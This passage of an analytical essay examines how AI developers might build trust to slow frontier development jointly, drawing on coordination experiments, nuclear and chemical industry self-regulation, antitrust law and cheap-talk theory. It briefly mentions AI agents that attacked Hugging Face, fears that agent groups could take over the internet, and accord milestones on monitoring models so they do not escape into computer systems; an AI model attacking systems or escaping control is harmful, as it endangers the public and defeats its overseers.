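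Groups were most vulnerable when they expanded. In the growth sessions, 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest choice came when new members arrived. One group came to expect a fall of 1 whenever someone joined, and some of its members lowered their choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let four "managers" decide how fast to add players. All four added them too fast at first, and cooperation dropped. Two started again more slowly and ended with 12 players coordinating at 6 and 7.

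These samples are small, and if each group counts as one observation, the difference between the groups that grew and those that started large is only weakly significant. But Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) found something similar with a different design in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*. They let players leave their groups and let groups merge, and most communities ended up with large, efficient groups. These grew from small ones whose members made the maximum effort and trusted each other not to panic when somebody's effort briefly dipped.

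If AI developers followed this approach, a few would begin to cooperate, keep a record that others could see, and admit new members slowly. This would favour the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a standards body among themselves first. Weber's students, however, earned a fixed fee while they waited to join and could not harm the group, whereas developers outside an agreement can keep racing, which may force the founders to expand before they are ready.

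### Starting with small stakes

Developers can also limit what they risk at first. In Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), two partners don't know whether they can trust each other. They jointly choose how much is at stake, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and untrustworthy partners soon reveal themselves. Two trustworthy partners can end up cooperating no matter how pessimistic they were at the start.

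In the two-stage trial slowdown discussed earlier, no trial could separate the two types if trust was below 2/7. A longer relationship makes separation possible, because a trustworthy developer has more to gain from lasting cooperation. Suppose both developers have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. A patient developer gives future payoffs a weight of 0.9, so the threat of retaliation makes it trustworthy. An impatient one gives them a weight of 0.2, too low for retaliation to deter it. Each thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is patient. They agree to a trial period with payoffs *s* times those of each later period.

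Holding back in the trial costs a developer *s* if its rival is patient and also holds back, and 2*s* if its rival is impatient and races. The expected cost is 0.1*s* + 0.9(2*s*) = 1.9*s*. What it gets in return depends on its type:

- A patient developer has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 2 in every later period. This is worth 0.1 × 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8, so it holds back if *s* is below 0.95.
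- An impatient developer has a 10 per cent chance of racing against a trusting rival in the next period, which would give it 5 instead of 2. This is worth 0.1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so it races in the trial if *s* is above 0.03.

The trial therefore separates the types if its stakes are between 3 and 95 per cent of the later ones. If trust were only 1 per cent, the range would be 0.3 to 9 per cent. Very suspicious developers can still begin to cooperate, but they have to start with lower stakes.

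The stakes must not rise too steeply, though. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) study a prisoner's dilemma played twice and argue that the stakes should be higher in the second round, but not much higher. Otherwise, selfish players can hide their type in the first round, as they can in a trial slowdown that is too short. In the example above, if an impatient developer expected racing alone in the next period to be worth 100 instead of 5, it would gain 1.96 by waiting, so it would hold back in any trial that a patient developer would accept.

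Some experimental evidence also supports raising the stakes step by step. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) found that groups coordinated better at high stakes when the stakes had risen gradually than under two other treatments. AI developers could start by sharing incident reports, then test each other's models before release, and only later agree to delay a release. But if they expect a single breakthrough to be worth far more than everything before it, their good behaviour in the early steps is weak evidence of what they will do when it comes.

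### How nuclear operators watched one another

American nuclear operators had to build most of their cooperation on safety after the March 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees credits the industry with surprising success in regulating itself and describes a transformation of its safety standards and management.

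The institute relies on peer review. It sends teams of inspectors to every plant, and many of them are experienced operators who know where to look for problems. It also grades the plants and shows the results to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry, point out that revealing a company's poor performance can embarrass it even in private.

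Operators had a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the government regulator, writes that the accident made operators realise they were in effect one another's insurers under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant could hardly get insurance without it.

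The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of an operator. The NRC then made its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked its reputation, its insurance and its licence to run the plant.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The accident itself gave operators a reason to be more careful, and there was no comparable group of American operators outside the institute. The regulator was not always strict. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and found that it had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

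The relationship has at least lasted. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) lists INPO as a joint preparer, 47 years after the accident. A sceptic could see that as another sign that the regulator and the industry are too close.

### Responsible Care without sanctions

The chemical industry also responded to a disaster, the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who did not live near a chemical plant barely distinguished between companies, so a company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

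In 1989, the industry's main US trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required its members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, to join. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies had to have, but each company set its own targets for results. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

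Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

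Companies with poor records may join an industry programme to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also adopt the programme's rules on paper without doing the work, which is a form of moral hazard. In both cases, a shared history of membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

King and Lenox compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies. In one analysis, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between plants, they found no clear effect of membership. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

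In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger question both results. The first analysis did not correct for the possibility that companies with the most difficult pollution problems were more likely to join. The second depended on the few plants whose membership status changed, and on figures for changes in output that were unreliable because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

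To correct for these problems, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a company's other plants to help predict whether the company would join. If political pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Their data covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001.

They too found no benefit from membership. Members' plants cut pollution per employee no more than similar plants owned by non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The raw figures made the programme look like a great success, because this kind of pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants in the 1990s and by only 2.6 per cent elsewhere.

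In 2002 the industry replaced the programme's codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later called the programme's development remarkable and singled out its mandatory compliance and auditing. But adopting these procedures does not establish that pollution fell, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, too early to show whether certification reduced it.

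### Could AI developers do the same?

In both the chemical and nuclear industries, one company's failure hurt the others. Nash, who studied environmental codes at American trade associations, found that they emerged in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. But a shared reputation gives companies more reason to join a programme than to comply with it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation. A chemical company that cleaned up its plants paid the full cost, while the whole industry benefited from the better reputation. Nuclear operators shared the financial cost of an accident as well as the damage to their reputation, so each had a reason to check on the others.

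AI developers are partly in this position, since one company's disaster could lead to strict laws for all of them. But a smaller accident might send customers to the company's rivals. After the attack on Hugging Face, no agreement required other developers to pay for the damage. Developers could create a stronger common interest by insuring one another, for example through a fund that compensates victims of any member's models. Each would then have a financial reason to inspect the others.

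Outside enforcement may be the most important difference between the two industries. INPO could report an operator to a regulator that could close its plant, while the chemical association's most serious threat was expulsion. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned would at first be more like the chemical association, because it would have no government oversight, whereas its model, FINRA, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Antitrust law also makes it risky for AI developers to punish each other, as it did for chemical companies.

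Rivalry is a greater problem for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. In 1979, most nuclear operators were utilities with local monopolies and regulated prices, so a company did not lose customers by helping another run its reactor safely. An AI developer that helped a rival might lose customers to it, and an inspector from a rival could also learn valuable secrets. Developers could use independent inspectors instead, but they would give up some of the expertise and peer pressure that INPO gets from sending operators to judge other operators.

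AI developers may also have less time. The chemical industry took 13 years to add outside verification. Nuclear operators set up their institute within months of an accident, but they expected to run their plants for decades, so they stood to lose many years of cooperation. A developer that expects superintelligence within a few years has far fewer years of cooperation to lose.

Developers can make up for some of this by dealing with each other more often. The 11 easy rounds that A needed to trust B would take 11 years if they cooperated once a year, but less than three if they checked each other's models every quarter. Harder tests would take even less time. If B delayed two profitable releases when an untrustworthy developer would have done so only half the time, A could learn as much in six months.

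## How much common knowledge have AI developers built so far?

AI developers are not strangers to one another. By the spring of 2026 they had made safety promises together, agreed to exchange warnings and tested one another's models. Each event gave some of them new information:

| Date | Event | What it made known | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and to withhold any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set | What each company considers dangerous in its own work | The public |
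| March 2025 | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities | Whatever a member chooses to report | The members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's released models | How the models behaved with some safeguards relaxed | The public |
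| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | That Anthropic may carry on if it has no significant lead over a competitor | The public |

The companies kept the Seoul promises unevenly. The leading American developers all published a safety policy, although xAI had only a draft by the February 2025 deadline. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The signatories had appointed no one to settle such disputes, so a rival could interpret the same facts as a broken promise or as ordinary practice.

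OpenAI and Anthropic showed some trust by letting each other test their models and publish any faults they found. But the models were already on the market, so neither company had to delay anything. They learned how each other's products behaved, and their staff gained some practice working together, but neither learned whether the other would give up a lead.

Anthropic's old pledge was to stop regardless of what its competitors did, apart from the exception Mengesha noted. A trustworthy rival that believed this could hold back without wondering what Anthropic thought of it, because restraint was worth 4 to the rival and racing only 3. Under the new policy, Anthropic's decision depends on how far ahead it is, so rivals have to estimate its lead as well as its intentions.

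In June 2026, Anthropic made a more encouraging statement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In the terms of the running example, Anthropic was claiming to be trustworthy. But a developer gives up nothing by making such a promise if at least one rival is certain to refuse. A blogger at Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, describes the statement as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep.

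Felstead also recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. He thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Developers could all see how many people were worried, but that gave them no reason to expect their competitors to pause.

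### The letter of July 2026

By the end of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, had signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that once AI systems automate AI research, their capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier.

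John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Many signatories probably already knew that people at rival companies shared their concern. The public list also let each of them see who else had signed and know that the others could see it too. An announcement can matter in this way even if everyone already knows its content, as in the muddy children puzzle.

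However, they said only that the world may need the option to buy time and that no company could easily slow down alone. They did not say that their employers would hold back if others did. Most of them could not have promised this, since only one of the 20 people at the top of the list, Amodei, is a chief executive.

The signatories also had different reasons, which they gave in personal comments:

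- Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies to slow a race towards AI that rapidly improves itself.
- Dawn Song of Meta points to AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software.
- Edward Hughes of Inherent wants time to understand how AI will change society.
- Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thinks US support is essential to the liberties of the free world.

People with these concerns could all support a slowdown but disagree about when to end it. Someone worried about software weaknesses might be satisfied once companies had repaired the most important ones. Someone worried about how AI changes society might want to wait until those changes were understood, which could take years. Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government, and their design would have to settle when a slowdown ends.

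### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, a chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He was convinced of this because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

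He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

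Anthropic committed immediately to embedded evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. It made no such commitment to limit speed, because Amodei thought limits would require the whole industry to act together, with government help.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Because they all responded in public to the same text, each knew that the others had read it and broadly approved.

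The replies differed in how much they promised. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that within a day Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, so his rivals learned one thing OpenAI intended to do. Musk posted that "Dario is right", but he didn't tell them which of the steps his company would take.

The essay may also have raised doubts about voluntary restraint. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei argued that regulation would be the most effective way to pace development because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. His rivals could infer that he did not expect all of them to hold back voluntarily, and in the assurance game that doubt matters as much as his good intentions.

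Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also doubts the intentions. He points out that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. A listing adds shareholders who may object when the company gives up revenue, though it does not make a model more dangerous.

### The White House Accord

Reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards authority showed other developers that the three rivals wanted common standards, but it was too early to tell whether any of the three would follow them.

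The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covered more of the industry. It is voluntary, and it took a second meeting to attach dates to it. On 3 December, officials met representatives of all six companies. CNA (2026) lists the milestones that the White House announced afterwards:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
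| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor for the same purpose |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment, so that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

These milestones give the companies a short list of tasks with the same dates for everyone, which they lacked after the Seoul summit. They also establish contacts for incidents. If a model escapes, a rival will at least know that its developer has a team, an auditor and a board committee responsible for dealing with the escape.

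However, none of the tasks limits the speed of development. A company could complete all five and still race, so completing them is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that developer B is trustworthy. A trustworthy developer would have a 98 per cent chance of completing each task, and an untrustworthy one a 90 per cent chance, because hiring an auditor costs little compared with losing a race. If B completes all five, and A treats each as a separate test, A's estimate rises to about 51 per cent, which is still below the two-thirds A needs before it will hold back.

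A would learn much more if B missed the first deadline, because A's estimate would fall from 40 per cent to about 12. The Accord may therefore be better at exposing an unreliable company than at proving the others reliable, provided that outsiders can see who has missed a deadline. Rivals can easily check whether a company has announced a process, but not whether the process works.

The December meeting also produced a small example of common knowledge about a risk. Officials and companies jointly restated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. All six companies therefore knew the others' official position on that danger. They could use the same method to announce that a danger was serious.

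### Two statements on 30 November

Three days before that meeting, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down unilaterally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards it. The company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

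He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay could erase almost half of its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says will make up for some of the lost time.

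Rivals also have to take the dates on trust. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The blogger still believes that the company postponed something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors did not appear to treat the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, although an imminent addition to global share indexes may explain part of the rise. A delay works less well as a costly signal when investors welcome it.

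Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Rivals now know the rule's trigger and duration, which is more than most earlier statements told them. But Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

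It is less clear what Anthropic would do if every other developer offered to stop. At Davos in January, Amodei agreed with Hassabis about a pause that included every competitor, and in June the Anthropic Institute expected to join a verified one. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this to mean a pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei whether he would want one that included everybody. His rivals need the same answer, because they can be fairly sure that Anthropic prefers a slower race, but not that it would stop if they did.

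A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI was describing the problem that A faces in the running example.

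OpenAI proposed to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely pieces, so lower is better. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how monitoring would need to improve before they cross each threshold.

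UA.News reports that Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. The resulting figures can differ widely. Suppose two models give the same probability to a text, but the first model's software divides it into 100 pieces and the second's into 200. If the first model has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the text no better. Developers would have to agree on the test text and the method of calculation before they could use published figures to determine who had crossed a threshold.

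An agreed threshold could still help, because a known danger point made cooperation much easier in the climate experiments. But those players were sure to lose money if they fell short. A perplexity threshold would have the same effect only if crossing it too early brought a guaranteed loss, such as a ban on releasing the model. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules, but Amodei wants regulators to be able to block it.

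### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced separate pauses, and antitrust law gives them a reason to keep acting separately. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering the justification, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause could count as a limit on output because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

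Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because most victims of a disaster would have had no part in any transaction. A company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials decided not to.

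The legal risk depends on how the developers design the pause. Of the four versions that Alaga and Schuett described, voluntary pausing is the safest, since a company that decides alone has made no agreement. A formal pausing agreement is the riskiest. A mutual auditor that signs a separate contract with each company is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead observes that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help to prove that an agreement exists. A court could therefore use the evidence that helps companies trust each other to find that they broke the law.

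Even a public offer can create legal trouble. In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting its competitor Budget to raise prices, partly through remarks its chairman made on an earnings call, and U-Haul settled. An AI developer that announces a six-week delay is only describing its own plans, but a promise to wait another six weeks if its rivals do the same looks more like an invitation. Yet rivals in an assurance game most need to hear that conditional promise.

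The four subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 would have to show that the companies had agreed to something. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. The plaintiffs can point to public endorsements made within hours of Amodei's essay, while the companies can answer that he said limits on pace still needed government support. Antitrust cases often take years, so developers may not learn from this one what they are allowed to do until long after they need to know.

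### Safe harbours and reforms

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some kinds of cooperation by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and production ventures. If the members notify the government in advance, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, not triple. Holland & Knight consider it and other exemptions only partial protection. The act helps companies that do research together, whereas pacing would require them to do some research more slowly. It also covers organisations that develop standards but not the companies that take part in them, so it might protect the planned Standards Authority but not Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

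The presence of officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that the government had known of and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave them no immunity. The Accord probably carries less antitrust risk than a pacing agreement would, because its milestones concern internal controls and do not limit what the companies develop or sell.

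Government guidance could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that new guidelines could explain when courts should weigh a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies did something similar in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. But neither guidelines nor a favourable reply would prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

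Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Amodei's November proposal is of this kind. It would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and would let regulators block the training of models whose safeguards had not kept up. Such a law would also create much of the common knowledge needed, because every developer would know the rule and know that the others had to follow it, including those that never endorsed pacing. But Felstead considered action by Congress the least likely option in the near term.

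### Who gains if the leaders slow down?

Critics suspect the companies of wanting protection from competition. Townhall reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law to "form a cartel". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. On this view, the leading developers would make their products scarcer and keep new competitors out.

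Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes how this could work even if Anthropic accepts the rules first. The company could take on a burden voluntarily, then ask governments to impose it on competitors less able to bear it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A $10 million audit costs a company with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.02 per cent of that revenue, but costs one with $50 million 20 per cent. Townhall contrasts audits with legal liability, which grows with the harm a company's products do, and complains that Amodei's first essay did not mention liability.

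Amodei answers part of this in his second essay. According to Diario TI, the law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would not need the audit until it came close to the leaders. Amodei also wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes with approval, that regulation should not weaken developers' existing liability. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, adds that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly. A new company that reached the frontier would still face rules that its established competitors had helped write.

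If the critics are right about the profits, the leading companies should find pacing easier to sustain. Suppose weaker competition raises the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 5. A then needs to be only 50 per cent confident that B will hold back, instead of 67 per cent, to do the same. But rivals would learn less about each other from compliance, because even a developer that cared nothing about safety would have a reason to comply. Customers would bear part of the burden through higher prices and slower improvements.

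Developers outside the group may also gain. Townhall puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leaders halved their speed while the others progressed at the leaders' former pace, a four-month gap would close in eight months, because the leaders would make four months' progress and the others eight. A gap of 6 to 12 months would close in one to two years.

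This probably overstates the danger, since companies that copy the leaders' methods would have less to copy. Amodei also wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, which would slow some of the outsiders. Still, the calculation shows why developers might accept a slowdown of a few months but refuse one that lasts for years unless the companies behind them join.

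The benefits of pacing are also uncertain. Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn things from today's models that they could not learn from the weaker ones of 2023. Il Foglio objects that Amodei does not explain how the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test with safeguards deliberately disabled, supports his forecast for the whole internet. Others think pacing is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

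This disagreement affects whether developers can cooperate. A developer that thinks extra time achieves little may value mutual restraint at only 2, and would then race even if it were certain that everyone else would hold back. Evidence that Anthropic's six weeks had produced a safer model might change its mind, but declarations of concern from its rivals would not.

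## When can one developer believe what another discloses?

The chief executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 gave up almost nothing by doing so, and their rivals had to decide how much to infer from the endorsement. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, and a listener can learn more from them when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models how the amount a listener can learn depends on how closely their interests match.

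Suppose developer A has measured a danger on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely. Developer B wants to slow its work by a percentage equal to the danger, but A wants B to slow by 10 points more. If B took A's figures literally, A would add 10 to each. B would then subtract 10, A would add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

B can still believe a vaguer message. If A reports only whether the danger is below or above 30, B slows by 15 or 65 per cent, the averages of the two ranges. At a danger of exactly 30, A would like B to slow by 40 per cent, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30, A prefers 15, and above it A prefers 65, so A has no reason to lie. No more precise report is credible in this example. If A wanted B to slow by 25 points more than B wanted to, B would ignore A's reports.

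A promise is harder to believe than a measurement. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, sets out Aumann's 1990 argument about games like the running example. If B believes A's promise to hold back, A gains whether it intends to race or to keep the promise. If it keeps the promise, its payoff rises from 0 to 4. A will therefore promise to hold back whatever it intends. B can work this out, so B learns nothing from the promise.

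The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. If A expects B to believe the promise, A gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. If A would want to keep a promise once B believed it, B may have good reason to believe it. Both arguments are consistent, so experiments are needed to show which describes people better.

### Promises in the laboratory

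Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let players announce their intentions before choosing. In one of their games, a safe option paid 800 whatever the other player did, and a risky option paid 1,000 if both players took it and nothing to a player who took it alone. As Charness reports, these were the results in the last 11 of 22 rounds:

| Who sent a message | Both took the risky option |
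|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| One player | 53% |
| Both players | 90% |

These payoffs do not test Aumann's argument, though, because a player who takes the safe option gets 800 whatever the other player does, and so has no reason to mislead anyone.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, added that reason. They ran the same game with some of their 160 participants in Manchester, and a slightly different one with the rest. In the new game, the safe option paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so even a player who meant to play safe gained from promising to take the risk. Both players sent messages:

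| | No motive to mislead | Motive to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Both took the risk, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who kept a promise to take the risk | 87% | 45% |
| Only one took the risk, without messages | 30% | 27% |
| Only one took the risk, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |

The new game also required more confidence in the other player (87.5 per cent instead of 80), but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because people behaved much the same in both games when they could not talk. The last row should worry developers most, because it shows that when players had a motive to mislead, messages left more of them taking the risk alone. In the running example, that means holding back alone for a payoff of 0.

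Charness got much better results with 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down an intended choice, and the other read it before choosing. When taking the risk required two-thirds confidence, as in the running example, both players took it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent without messages. Charness then repeated the Manchester game with these written, one-way messages, and both players again took the risk 84 per cent of the time.

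With the same payoffs, the figure was 18.5 per cent in one city and 84 per cent in the other. Charness reaches no firm conclusion about why, but suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that a written note may be more credible than a computer message, or that the two groups may have had different expectations of other people.

In another version of the game, both players took the risk 88 per cent of the time when the sender wrote the message before choosing, but only 38 per cent when the sender chose first. Farrell had predicted a difference, since someone who has already decided to play safe can only gain by misleading the other player. A developer that has booked the computing power for its next training run is in a similar position, so its rivals have more reason to doubt what it says about that run.

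Promises were very poor evidence of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate and only 7 of those did. A developer does not know which game its rival is in, so a promise gives it limited assurance. Suppose trustworthy and untrustworthy developers both promise to hold back, and the trustworthy ones keep their promises about 96 per cent of the time and the untrustworthy ones about 10 per cent, as Charness's senders did in the two games. If A thinks B is equally likely to be either type, it puts the probability that B will hold back at 53 per cent, so it races. Talk can help two developers that already trust each other settle on holding back, but it does little to create that trust.

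### How silence becomes bad news

A developer can lie about its intentions, but if its rivals can check a safety result, it can only hide that result, not lie about it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that hiding may not work either. As DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) summarise the finding in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, under a range of conditions, people who can prove what they know end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything. Economists call this unravelling.

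Suppose developers have safety levels from 1 to 5, all equally likely. Each knows its own level, can prove it for free, and wants others to think it as high as possible. If nobody disclosed, others would assume the average, which is 3. The process then runs as follows:

1. Developers at levels 4 and 5 disclose, because 3 underrates them.
2. Only levels 1 to 3 are now silent, so others read silence as 2. Level 3 discloses.
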